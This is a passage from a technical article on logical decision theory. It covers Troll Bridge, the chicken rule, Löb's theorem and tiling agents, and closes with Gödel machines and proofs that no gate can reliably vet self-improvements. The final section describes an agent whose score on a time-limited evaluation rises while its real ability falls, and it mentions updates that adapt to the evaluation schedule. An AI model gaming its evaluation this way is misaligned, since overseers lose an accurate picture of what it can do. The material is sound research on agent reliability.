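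Drescher's original problem is harder. The agent might prove that relying on any proof beyond a certain length will leave it with only $1,000. It should then ignore longer proofs, but Slepnev acknowledged that his agents couldn't act on this conclusion. Stopping early also fails if the predictor uses PA+1 and the agent uses PA, because the agent can't prove that the predictor's system is reliable, no matter how early it stops. One can also amend the problem so that the agent gets nothing unless it first prints a complete simulation of the predictor, in which case it can't avoid learning the prediction.

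Another proposal gives the agent a degree of confidence in the predictor's stronger axioms instead of a proof that they are consistent. The proposal includes no proof that such an agent would take only the closed box, and it describes a way the agent might not. The agent could treat the fact that it takes both boxes as evidence that the predictor's axioms are inconsistent, and so once again calculate a misleading value for an action.

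## The Troll Bridge problem

The chicken rule protects an agent from spurious proofs by making it take any action it proves it won't take. Sam Eisenstat found a problem in which the rule itself leads to a misleading proof. Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) presents the problem through a story that he tentatively credits to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. An agent wants to cross a bridge with a troll under it. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The agent can also wade through a stream, which is worse than crossing safely but better than being blown up.

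### The proof that the bridge will explode

In the simplest version, the agent reasons in PA, and the troll blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent. The agent's utility U is:

- 10 if it crosses and PA is consistent
- −10 if it crosses and PA is inconsistent
- 0 if it stays off the bridge.

The agent is essentially modal UDT, which takes the ten dollars in the ordinary five-and-ten problem. It first looks for a proof that crossing yields 10, then for a proof that staying yields 10. If it finds neither, it does the same for 0. It takes the action named in the first proof it finds, and stays if it finds none.

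Let C be the sentence "The agent crosses" and B the sentence C → U = −10. We can carry out the following argument in PA.

1. Suppose that PA proves B.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. Then PA proves C → U = 10 or C → U = 0, because the agent crosses only if it finds one of these proofs.
4. Either of these, combined with B, implies that the agent doesn't cross. So PA proves ¬C.
5. From ¬C, PA can prove C → U = 10. PA can verify that this proof exists and that it makes the agent cross, so PA also proves C. PA is therefore inconsistent.
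6. The troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
7. Lines 2 to 6 show that if the agent crosses, U = −10, which is B. So PA ⊢ □B → B.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ B.

Line 5 depends on the agent's implicit chicken rule, since a proof that the agent won't cross would make it cross. (Demski's own version applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. A commenter pointed out that this isn't valid in general, but taking the assumptions in the order above avoids the difficulty.)

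The agent therefore proves that crossing yields −10. It also proves, directly from the definition of U, that staying yields 0. If PA is sound, the agent doesn't cross.

The chain of worlds used earlier for modal agents shows where the agent's certainty comes from. The agent crosses at world 0, where PA counts as inconsistent and the bridge therefore explodes, and it stays at every later world. So PA is inconsistent in every model of PA in which the agent crosses.

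### A sensible decision for a doubtful reason

Demski finds the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode crazy. The agent should arguably be uncertain what would happen. It also reasons as if it could make PA inconsistent by crossing a bridge. Demski doesn't criticise the agent for staying off the bridge, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent. The agent can't prove that, and an agent that acts only on proofs can't take a chance.

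A stronger proof system does not fully solve the problem, as in Fallenstein's variant of the five-and-ten problem. An agent that used PA+1 would cross and get 10, but it would face the original problem again if the troll tested PA+1 instead of PA.

Eisenstat first used the problem against a conjecture about proof length. Scott Garrabrant had suggested informally that if PA has a short proof of X → Y, and any proof of X → ¬Y is much longer, then Y would really have happened if X had been true. The conjecture gives the right answer in the ordinary five-and-ten problem, where the proof that taking the 10 yields ten dollars is very short.

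The universe in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* is Troll Bridge with different payoffs, where action 1 corresponds to crossing and action 2 to staying. PA proves that action 1 yields 0 but not that it yields 10, so Garrabrant's conjecture implies, unintuitively, that the agent would have got 0 by taking action 1.

Eisenstat also gave a version in which PA proves both statements but one proof is much longer. He limited the length of the proofs that the agent searches. PA can then prove that action 1 yields 10 by simulating the agent's full run, which ends with action 2, but any such proof exceeds the agent's limit. The proof that action 1 yields 0 remains short. The lengths differ as the conjecture requires, but the conjecture still selects the wrong answer.

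Eisenstat argues that the proof reasons backwards, from an effect to its cause. It assumes that the agent takes action 1, infers that the proof search that causes this action succeeded, and then draws conclusions about PA. In a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which, one evaluates an action by first cutting the links from its causes, so that one can reason forwards to its effects but not backwards to its causes. Eisenstat noted that logic had no good equivalent of this operation.

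Others tried to rescue the idea. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* describes a related conjecture from a workshop discussion with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell, but Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too. *Counterfactual Induction* modifies logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences, so that proof length determines what would happen even in impossible worlds. This makes the answers well defined, but Eisenstat had objected that proof length can give wrong answers.

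### An agent that can weigh risks

An agent that works with probabilities should be able to accept a small risk for a large gain. Demski considers one that assigns probability 0 to every sentence that PA refutes, and therefore 1 to every sentence that PA proves. It chooses as follows:

- If P(C) = 0, it crosses.
- If P(¬C) = 0, it stays.
- Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if the two are equal.

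The first two rules form a probabilistic chicken rule, which covers the cases where an expected utility is undefined. The troll now blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses because of the first rule.

With B again standing for C → U = −10, the proof is shorter than before.

1. Suppose that PA proves B and that the agent crosses.
2. It crosses either because P(C) = 0 or because crossing has the higher expected utility.
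3. Crossing doesn't have the higher expected utility, because PA proves that it yields −10, and staying yields 0.
4. So the agent crosses because P(C) = 0, and the troll blows up the bridge.
5. Therefore PA ⊢ □B → B, and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ B.

The chicken rule is one of the two possible reasons for crossing in line 2 and the only one left in line 4. If the agent assigns probability 0 only to sentences that PA refutes, and PA is sound, the rule never makes the agent cross and has an effect only inside the proof.

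The agent is now certain that crossing would yield −10, so it stays. It would also stay if the explosion yielded only −0.000001. With such a small loss and a possible gain of 10, crossing is a good bet unless the explosion is at least 99.99999 per cent likely.

The agent may think its logic is very unlikely to be inconsistent. But it calculates the expected utility of crossing by assuming that it crosses, and it has proved that it would cross only if P(C) = 0. That assumption rules out every case in which its reasoning works properly, however likely those cases were beforehand. Demski considers this an outright mistake, unlike the proof-based agent's decision.

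Changing how the agent breaks ties doesn't help. If it crosses when the expected utilities are equal, Demski has the troll blow up the bridge in that case too, and the proof works as before.

### Crossing at random

Demski objects that random exploration, which would make the agent cross now and then so that it can see that the bridge is safe, is very similar to the chicken rule. The probabilistic version of that rule could be extended from actions with probability 0 to any action with a probability below some small ε. Exploration also takes each action with a small probability, but the randomness comes from outside the agent. If the chicken rule is a dumb reason to cross, a random number is too.

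Demski therefore has the troll blow up the bridge when the agent is exploring, as well as when PA is inconsistent. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10 in some round, and the agent crosses in that round. It can't have crossed because crossing looked better, so either it was exploring or PA is inconsistent and P(C) was 0. The bridge explodes in both cases. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10. The agent then crosses only when it explores, and the bridge explodes each time, so the agent's experience confirms the proof.

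An agent that learns only by trial and error may also fail to cross if the troll punishes exploration, but Demski doesn't count this as a real Troll Bridge problem. If such an agent starts out believing that crossing is a good idea, it crosses deliberately, gets 10, and keeps crossing. The troll could prevent this by punishing anyone without a record of safe crossings, but then nobody could build up such a record, and an agent that learned to stay away would be making no mistake. In Troll Bridge, the agent refuses to cross regardless of its initial beliefs, even though it seems that it could cross safely.

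More surprisingly, Demski claims that an agent using logical induction, which revises its probabilities in response to both proofs and experience, might successfully cross a long series of troll bridges, then find the Löbian proof and stop. He omits the proof of this claim because it is more complicated than in the other cases. A logical inductor's probabilities are prices in a market where traders bet on sentences, so one way to test the claim would be to give 90 per cent of the initial wealth to a trader whose bets are designed to make the agent cross. If that trader could keep the agent crossing, the claim would need qualifying.

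### The Smoking Lesion

Demski compares Troll Bridge with the Smoking Lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. This theory tells an agent to calculate the expected utility given each action and choose the action with the highest, which is the one that would be the best news. In the Smoking Lesion, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. An evidential agent that would enjoy smoking doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, even though refraining doesn't remove the lesion.

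In Troll Bridge, inconsistency corresponds to the lesion in the smoking lesion problem, since it would make both the agent cross and the bridge explode. The agent refuses to cross because crossing would indicate that it was inconsistent. Demski sees proof-based decision theory as a version of evidential decision theory, because in both the agent adds the action to what it knows and works out what follows, as though it had observed itself taking the action. He calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion" because he is generally dissatisfied with how the original problem is set up.

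Dropping the chicken rule in response to the Troll Bridge problem would bring back the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, and one of these could stop the agent from crossing a safe bridge. Demski calls this a catch-22, since such proofs are much more common than troll bridges.

### Is the agent making a mistake?

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* thought the proof-based agent's reasoning sounded sane in plain English. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and hence that it is consistent. By Gödel's theorem it would then be inconsistent, so the bridge would blow up and the agent should not cross.

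Demski agreed that this wasn't obviously pathological, but compared it to the reasoning of a chess player who sees that sacrificing the queen leads to checkmate in four moves. The player concludes that the sacrifice is a bad idea, because only poor players put their queen in danger and a poor player would bungle the next four moves. Demski thought this was backwards, because the player should work out where a move leads before deciding that it is a poor player's move.

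The commenter replied that someone who has played badly all day might sensibly avoid risky sacrifices. Demski accepted this and narrowed his objection. It is reasonable to expect to play badly after a move that looks bad for independent reasons, but it is circular to think a move is bad only because one would play badly after it, and to expect to play badly only because the move was bad. He conceded that the proof-based agent might be more like the sensible player, since it would never take a risk unless something had gone wrong. But he thought the probabilistic agent's reasoning was completely wrong, because that agent could cross as a calculated risk.

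Another commenter suggested that the agent's conclusion is correct for an observer. Someone who knows the agent's code and sees the agent start to cross should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. But an agent that is still deciding needs to know what crossing would cause. Demski agreed, and this seems to be the best explanation of why the proof is valid but a poor guide to action.

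Some supporters of proof-based decision theory consider the problem unfair. They told Demski that it makes perfect sense for the agent to think it controls whether PA is consistent, so the troll shouldn't punish it for bad reasoning. Demski thinks almost everything depends on this point. He adapts the troll to each decision theory, choosing something that the theory's own supporters would consider dumb, but he doesn't give a general definition of a dumb reason. One commenter suggested "crossing despite a proof that crossing is bad", and argued that any reasonable agent would then fail. Demski replied that this definition assumes that proofs are the right way to evaluate actions, which Troll Bridge calls into question.

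He also admits that such cases may never arise in practice, except perhaps if something like alien superintelligences trolled an artificial one. He values the example as a simple test for theories of counterfactuals, but accepts that it may be too hard for any theory to pass.

### Agents that miss the proof or ignore it

Real agents don't know every consequence of their beliefs. In a comment, Andrew Jacob Sauer objected that such an agent doesn't need a proof that crossing yields 10. It could cross based on a rule of thumb that crossing is 99 per cent likely to be safe, so the step from "the agent crossed" to "PA proved that crossing yields 10 or 0" fails.

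Demski's probabilistic version avoids that step, but it still assumes that the agent believes whatever PA proves. The discussion turned to what □B means for a limited agent. If it means that PA proves B, the agent may not have found the proof, and may cross because crossing still looks good. If it means that the agent has found a proof, only finitely many sentences count as provable, and the ordinary Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Demski chose the second meaning and appealed to Critch's bounded version. He conceded that this requires further assumptions, because a bounded search may not find the right proof. His reply makes the result plausible for an agent that searches long enough, but he didn't work out the details.

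An agent might also stop thinking before it reaches the proof. One commenter said they would cross this way, by reasoning that they were generally sensible, concluding that the troll would probably leave them alone, and thinking no further. Demski replied that thinking more is usually a good idea, so the agent needs a way to tell when it isn't. The agent would have to stop early, because the Löbian proof is short, but an agent's earliest thoughts are its least reliable.

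The same commenter suggested letting the agent find the proof and then return to its earlier beliefs. Demski replied with an example in which a powerful being, Omega, rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent realises that Omega is doing so. An agent that realises this and then erases the thought no longer knows which action earns the reward, but Omega still punishes it.

A looser connection between probabilities and proofs could also block the argument. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski considers this approach interesting but unprincipled. Tightening the connection improves the agent's beliefs by removing opportunities for others to win money from the agent. Recommending this everywhere except at troll bridges would be odd without a reason for the exception. He therefore looks for an agent that becomes certain of whatever it proves and still crosses.

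### Two theories of counterfactuals

Demski rejects two simpler theories before making his own proposal. According to the inferential theory, an agent should reason about an action exactly as it would about new information. A Bayesian agent updates on the action, and a proof-based agent adds it as an axiom. If the agent has proved that crossing leads to an explosion, then adding "I cross" lets it infer an explosion. Almost any version of this theory therefore fails at Troll Bridge.

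The subjective theory starts from an analogy with probability. The rules of probability determine which beliefs about the weather fit together, but not which of them to hold. Counterfactual beliefs might likewise be subjective apart from a few constraints. The minimal constraint is that if B would lead to A, and B happens, then A happens. An agent can therefore test a counterfactual belief about an action by taking that action.

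Such an agent crosses the bridge easily, because it can prove that crossing leads to an explosion and still give crossing a high counterfactual value. It doesn't need the chicken rule. It experiments only when it thinks the information is worth the expected loss, so it won't eventually press a button that destroys the world. Eisenstat originally presented Troll Bridge as an argument for this approach.

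Demski's main objection is that one can construct a Dutch book against any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, meaning its expectations given that it takes an action. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Roughly, an agent with two values for the same bet will buy it at one price and sell it at a lower one. Demski concludes that the two expectations should be equal, and Eisenstat eventually agreed.

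Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, questioned arguments of this sort in the comments on the post. She asked why it should matter that a trader could exploit an agent if nobody in the agent's environment can make those trades. Demski accepted that this was a weakness, but he still relied on such arguments because they tend to support principles that are appealing for other reasons.

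His second objection concerns learning. Suppose an agent repeatedly faces Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the open box and either $10 or nothing in the closed one. The agent starts by believing that its choice can't affect what is in the closed box. It takes only the closed box, receives $10, and concludes that it would have received $11 by taking both.

The agent never tests that conclusion, because it can't learn what would have happened on this occasion by taking both boxes on another. A trader who bet correctly that taking both boxes would yield $1 probably loses the money for good. With an ordinary conditional bet, the trader would get a refund whenever the agent didn't take both boxes. Demski calls the agent's failure to learn pathological, though he leaves open whether some cleverer trader could correct it.

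### Equal in fact but not by definition

Demski proposes a middle way in which counterfactual and conditional expectations agree in reality, but neither is calculated from the other. Suppose that at the troll bridge both are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying, so nobody can Dutch-book the agent. The Löbian argument begins by supposing that PA proves crossing yields −10. The conditional expectation for crossing then falls to −10, but the counterfactual expectation can stay at 10. The agent may then cross because crossing looks good, which isn't a dumb reason, so the bridge holds.

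The argument therefore can't derive B from □B, so Löb's theorem does not apply. Since no proof of B appears, the conditional expectation can also remain at 10. The two expectations would differ only in a situation that never arises.

The troll could instead punish any agent whose two expectations would differ in this way. Demski answers that the troll would then punish every agent that doesn't follow evidential decision theory, and evidential agents don't cross anyway. No agent could cross safely, so not crossing would no longer be a mistake.

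A commenter on *Troll Bridge* worried about trusting an agent that could ignore a proof about its own action. Demski acknowledged this drawback of his solution. He wants the agent to learn its counterfactuals from experience, for example by crossing many similar bridges, and to prefer what it learns to what it deduces.

Demski hadn't constructed an agent that does this. Stipulating that crossing is worth 10 doesn't explain why the two expectations should agree elsewhere. He wants constraints that make them converge as the agent learns, given good feedback, without forcing them to be equal at every moment. He suggests two ways to look for such constraints.

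One option is to add further axioms to the subjective theory. The other is to base counterfactuals on a new kind of conditional bet. The bookmaker refunds the bet if its condition turns out false, and its price doesn't automatically change when the agent proves that the condition implies a certain result. This would mean giving up the usual formula for conditional probability, P(A given B) = P(A and B)/P(B), even when P(B) isn't 0. Some philosophers already reject the formula as a definition because it fails when P(B) is 0, but Demski thinks his departure from it is more radical. The agent would probably still need the chicken rule, but that needn't revive the Löbian argument, since the agent might also have crossed because the new bets favoured crossing.

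Demski opened the post by calling the problem of counterfactuals "mostly settled", apart from some mathematics, and later wished he had put it more modestly. A commenter described a theory that was supposed to let the agent cross the bridge and avoid the Dutch book, but hadn't fully formalised it and had no account of how the agent would learn.

The discussion also covered infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's approach to agents that can't describe their environment exactly. Such an agent uses partial models of the world, and the aim is to guarantee that it does nearly as well as, or better than, the most useful of them predicts. Demski found it unclear how to pose an interesting Troll Bridge problem for this agent, because the theory doesn't require it to become certain of what it proves. He thought it might do well by discarding models that fail at the bridge. But a capable learner would probably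 come to reason logically inside its models, and how that reasoning avoided the Löbian proof would still need explaining. Kosoy suggested studying Troll Bridge with an infra-Bayesian form of modal logic, but said she didn't know what the result would be.

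## An agent that must trust a successor using the same proof system

The agent at the troll bridge has to judge one action of its own. An agent that can rewrite its code, or build another agent to carry on its work, also has to judge decisions its successor will make later, in situations the original agent can't foresee. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. They called these tiling agents because the design repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor.

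### One sufficient proof

The agent has a goal G and a proof system S that contains PA. It takes an action only if it has found a proof in S of a → G, where a is the sentence that the agent takes that action.

This rule avoids the failure in the five-and-ten problem. As Fallenstein explains, the agent needs a theorem only about the action it takes. Taking that action makes the first part of a → G true, so if S is sound, G is also true. Suppose G is "the agent gets at least seven dollars". The agent can take the ten-dollar bill, because S proves that this yields ten dollars. If S is sound, the agent will never take the five. The designer must decide in advance, however, what counts as good enough.

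### The Löbian obstacle

Now suppose that the agent can build a successor that follows the same rule with the same goal and the same system S. Let c be the sentence that the successor takes some particular action, and let □φ mean that S proves φ. The agent knows the successor's code, so it can prove

c → □(c → G).

To approve the successor, the agent needs to prove c → G. It could do so if it could also prove □(c → G) → (c → G), which says that if S proves the action is good, then it is. Since the agent doesn't know which actions the successor will consider, it would like to prove □φ → φ for every φ. But by Löb's theorem, S proves □φ → φ only when it proves φ. If S proved □φ → φ for every φ, it would prove every statement, including contradictions.

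The Löbian obstacle is therefore that the agent can approve an action by its successor only if S proves c → G directly, which is the theorem the successor was supposed to look for.

A small example shows how little the agent can trust its successor. Agent 1 is deciding whether to build Agent 0, which would only control a valve on a dam. The goal G is that the town below stays dry. S proves that the town stays dry if the valve stays shut and floods if the valve opens. Agent 0 opens the valve if and only if S proves b → G, where b is the sentence "Agent 0 opens the valve". For simplicity, Agent 0 can consult an oracle about what S proves.

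1. S ⊢ b ↔ □(b → G), from the code of Agent 0.
2. S ⊢ (b → G) ↔ ¬b, because opening the valve floods the town.
3. S ⊢ b ↔ □¬b, from lines 1 and 2.
4. S ⊢ □¬b → □b, because S can check any proof of ¬b, and line 3 then gives b.
5. S ⊢ b ↔ □⊥. Proofs of both b and ¬b would make S inconsistent, and an inconsistent system proves ¬b.

So Agent 0 opens the valve only if S is inconsistent. Anyone who believes that S is consistent can see that Agent 0 is safe to build. But Agent 1 can't approve Agent 0, because it would have to prove in S that S is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

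An agent usually builds a successor because the successor will think of things the agent hasn't. The agent therefore usually can't avoid general principles by checking everything the successor could do, though that would be feasible for one valve. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with the Vingean principle, which requires a theory of tiling to allow for an agent that can't predict what its successor will do. The agent must rely on more abstract facts about how the successor decides, a kind of reasoning that Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called Vingean reflection. The term "Vingean" refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who observed that an author can't write a character much cleverer than the author.

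### Successors with weaker systems

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker proof system. Let S<sub>0</sub> be PA, and let each S<sub>n+1</sub> be S<sub>n</sub> plus, for every sentence φ, the axiom "if S<sub>n</sub> proves φ, then φ". If PA is sound, all these systems are sound too. An agent that uses S<sub>5</sub> can approve a successor that uses S<sub>4</sub>, because it can prove that whatever S<sub>4</sub> proves is true. In the valve example, Agent 1 only needs to know that Agent 0's system is consistent.

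But this allows only finitely many generations of successors. An agent that uses S<sub>5</sub> has at most five generations of descendants, and the last one, which uses PA, can't approve another agent of its kind. Each generation can also prove less than its parent, although the purpose of self-modification was improvement. An agent that uses S<sub>ω</sub>, a system that contains every S<sub>n</sub>, can choose a successor as far up the series as it likes. But if it chooses one that uses S<sub>1000</sub>, that successor has at most a thousand generations of descendants. Extending the series to larger ordinals doesn't help either, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

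### Putting the goal off for ever

Suppose the series had no bottom, so that each of the systems T<sub>0</sub>, T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub> and so on proved that whatever the next one proves is true. The line of successors would never end. Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox, also from 2013, shows a problem with such a series.

An agent wants a button to be pressed at some time but doesn't care when. At step n, the current version of the agent uses T<sub>n</sub>. It leaves the button alone if T<sub>n</sub> proves that doing so will still lead to the button being pressed. Otherwise, it presses the button.

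1. T<sub>n</sub> proves that if version n+1 leaves the button alone, then T<sub>n+1</sub> proves that the button will still get pressed.
2. Because T<sub>n</sub> proves that T<sub>n+1</sub> is right, it follows in T<sub>n</sub> that the button gets pressed even if version n+1 leaves it alone.
3. If version n+1 presses the button, the button obviously gets pressed.
4. So T<sub>n</sub> proves that the button gets pressed whatever version n does, and version n leaves it alone.

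The same argument applies at every step, so every version proves that the button will be pressed and none presses it. All the systems therefore prove something false, even if none of them proves a contradiction. An agent using a single system with complete trust in itself would reason the same way, but by Löb's theorem that system would be inconsistent anyway.

The paradox depends on how much each system proves about the next. Fallenstein found an endless series of sound systems in which each one proves only that the next is consistent. To construct one such series, let T<sub>n</sub> be PA plus the axiom "if no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in the set theory ZFC, then T<sub>n+1</sub> is consistent". If ZFC is consistent, PA can verify the "if" part for any particular n by checking finitely many numbers, so T<sub>n</sub> proves that T<sub>n+1</sub> is consistent.

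Trust in consistency is enough for goals of the form "no disaster ever happens", if a program can check whether a disaster happens at any given time. Suppose T<sub>n+1</sub> proves that there will never be a disaster, but there is one at step 1,000. Since a program can check that step, T<sub>n+1</sub> also proves that the disaster happens, and so is inconsistent. A parent that knows T<sub>n+1</sub> is consistent can therefore rely on its proofs that no disaster ever happens.

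This doesn't work for "the button gets pressed at some time". If the button never gets pressed, no single step refutes the claim that it will be. So the agent can't put off pressing the button on the grounds that its successor is consistent, but it also can't delegate pressing it. The construction is also artificial, since it works only because nobody has found a contradiction in ZFC, which has nothing to do with the agent's task.

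### Keeping the same system

Fallenstein's parametric approach lets parent and successor use exactly the same system. Start with PA and add a constant, κ, that stands for some natural number without specifying which. Call the resulting system T, and add the following axiom for every formula φ:

If κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

A short induction shows that T is sound whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true. If all the axioms are true when κ is n, then everything T proves is also true when κ is n. That is the content of the new axioms when κ is n + 1, so they are true in that case too. Löb's theorem causes no trouble, because T proves its own reliability only on the condition that κ > 0, which it can't prove.

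Suppose a parent agent acting at time t must prove in T that there will be no disaster up to and including time t + κ. Its successor acts at time t + 1 and must prove that there will be none up to t + 1 + κ. If κ > 0, the parent may replace κ with κ − 1 in whatever the successor proves, which gives the required conclusion that there will be no disaster up to t + κ. If κ = 0, the parent only has to ensure that nothing goes wrong at time t. The parent can therefore approve the successor, which can approve its own successor in the same way, and so on indefinitely. Since T's theorems are true for every value of κ, an agent that proves there will be no disaster up to t + κ has in effect proved that there will never be one.

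The parent still gets a weaker guarantee each time it relies on its successor. A claim about a fixed date contains no κ to reduce, so the parent learns only that the claim is true if κ > 0. Goals that require achieving something are also harder to handle. An agent that has to prove the button will be pressed by t + κ must press it at once, because κ might be 0. This prevents procrastination, but it also rules out anything that takes preparation.

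### Acting on what is assertible

The obstacle arises even if the successor makes no decisions. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) considers a machine M that may act after verifying some sentence A. M builds an assistant to look for a proof of A in M's own system S, and the assistant reports that it has found one. M can conclude that A is provable but can't infer that A is true. It has to check the proof line by line, even though it can predict the result. M can face the same problem without an assistant if the proof that A is provable is very short but the proof of A itself is astronomically long.

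It isn't enough to let M act on a proof of □A as well as on a proof of A, because M might prove A ∨ □A without proving either disjunct. M ought to be allowed to act whichever disjunct is true, but the amended rule doesn't let it.

M might also need a claim about every number. Let A(n) be the sentence "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in S". S proves that, for every n, A(n) is provable in S. If n isn't the code of such a proof, S can verify this by a finite check, and if it is, S is inconsistent and proves everything. But S can't prove that A(n) is true for every n, since that would be a proof of its own consistency. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether some system could always infer "every case is true" from "each case is provable". This example shows that no consistent system that includes PA and has a computable list of axioms can.

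Ignoring the boxes also fails. PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1. Dropping "PA proves" from both halves of that conditional leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1".

Weaver's own remedy adds a predicate, "assertible", which applies to a sentence when there is a perfect rational justification for it. Under the added axioms, A implies that A is assertible, and a general claim is assertible if every instance of it is. Weaver leaves out the converse of the first axiom, that whatever is assertible is true, because accepting it would mean endorsing every justification, including ones that rely on the converse itself. A further axiom is that the system's main axioms are assertible. The extended system can then prove that all its theorems are assertible and that its own consistency is assertible.

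M may now act when it proves that A is assertible. An assistant's report is enough, because the system proves that whatever the assistant can prove is assertible. A proof of A ∨ □A is also enough, since each half implies that A is assertible. If M has a successor that also acts on what it can prove assertible, M concludes that it is assertible that A is assertible, which is one step further from A. Weaver proves that no number of such steps leads to a false sentence of arithmetic if the original axioms are true.

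To avoid a version of the Liar paradox, the system has to give up the law of excluded middle for sentences about assertibility. M also can't use the system to establish that A is true, which was its original goal. The proof that acting on assertibility is safe comes from outside the system and assumes that the original system is sound, so the designer still has to supply the trust that M can't derive.

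Other formal models of agents have the same weakness. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if one adds self-referential sentences. These include KD45, a logic of belief that allows false beliefs but not contradictory ones. Ruling out contradictory beliefs is enough to cause the inconsistency, because it means accepting "if the agent believes a contradiction, then there is a contradiction", and Löb's theorem applies to statements of that form. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the inconsistency.

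### Trust without proof

A different response is to stop requiring proofs of success. Demski and colleagues start from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. By their definition, one decision-maker trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. An agent's properties tile if its earlier self trusts its later self in this sense.

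This is quite a strict standard of rationality. Causal decision theory doesn't meet it, because an agent that uses the theory and expects to face Newcomb's problem would rather change itself beforehand.

Demski and colleagues study two versions of updateless decision theory. In UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its whole policy in a single step. A policy specifies an action for every observation the agent might make. They assume that a policy's utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. Any policy that involves self-modification then has the same utility as some policy that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

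They consider this result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision, so it never has to trust another decision. UDT 1.0 is closer to what they want, since it chooses an action for each observation separately, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between and a message telling it which attempt it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other attempt, it does best to press red on this one, so it may end up with $5 instead of $10. This gives the agent a good reason to change itself into a UDT 1.1 agent.

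The main theorem therefore assumes that no such coordination problem arises. The agent knows that the UDT 1.0 rule will choose its later action but, in keeping with the Vingean principle, doesn't have to know which action. Under some further assumptions, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. The theorem doesn't determine what the agent does if a modification looks exactly as good as leaving itself alone.

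Some of these further assumptions are severe. A self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation, and it can't force another self-modification. The agent must also value its later choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew the best available action. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and they concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The proof also requires the agent to have accurate expectations about its own expectations, which raises the problems of self-reference in another form. Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches.

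### Gödel machines and automatic gates

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a self-modifying agent that relies on proofs. It can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. If the new code will also rewrite itself based on proofs, the machine faces the Löbian obstacle. To show that the new code is better, it has to show that those later rewrites will be good, but often it can show only that its own axioms will imply that they are good.

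The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) takes its name from the Gödel machine but does not require proofs. It tests each change on a benchmark and keeps an archive of agents, according to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026). That paper also notes that published results for such systems report overall gains, which don't show whether any single edit addressed the failure that prompted it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, add that the system still depends on external benchmarks and on criteria designed by people.

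An automatic test used in place of the proof would also have limits. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no program for vetting replacements, which they call a gate, can always stop with an answer, accept only genuine improvements and accept all of them. In their simplest setting, an agent is a program that scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. The current agent outputs 0. The proposed replacement contains its own code and the gate's, and runs the gate on itself. If the gate accepts it, the replacement outputs 0 and is no improvement. If the gate rejects it, the replacement outputs 1, so the gate has rejected a genuine improvement.

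Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem, the classical result that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what other programs compute. They extend their result to a gate that only has to pick one improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains one. A gate that makes random choices also fails if it has to be right at least two thirds of the time on every input, because a program without randomness could try all the gate's random choices and calculate which answer is more likely. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad replacement harder to construct, but it still exists. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a human, since that isn't a computer program.

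A gate can still have one of the two guarantees. Moser and colleagues classify the Gödel machine as a gate that accepts only genuine improvements if its proof system is sound, but misses infinitely many of them. Although a program can list every improvement that has a proof, no program can list every genuine improvement, because showing that one agent is better may require showing that another runs forever.

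Both guarantees become possible if the gate considers only a limited number of proposals and judges each by what it does within a time limit. The gate can then run them all. A replacement can no longer run the gate and use the result against it, because running the gate would take longer than the time limit.

The guarantees now apply only to the score within the time limit, and that score can rise while the agent gets worse. Suppose an agent solves ten tasks, all too slowly to count. Each update makes it solve one task quickly and stop solving another. After five updates, its score has risen from zero to five, but the number of tasks it can solve at all has fallen from ten to five. Every update passed the gate without any attempt at deception. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, but they don't know how fast an agent could deteriorate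 if its updates adapted to the schedule.

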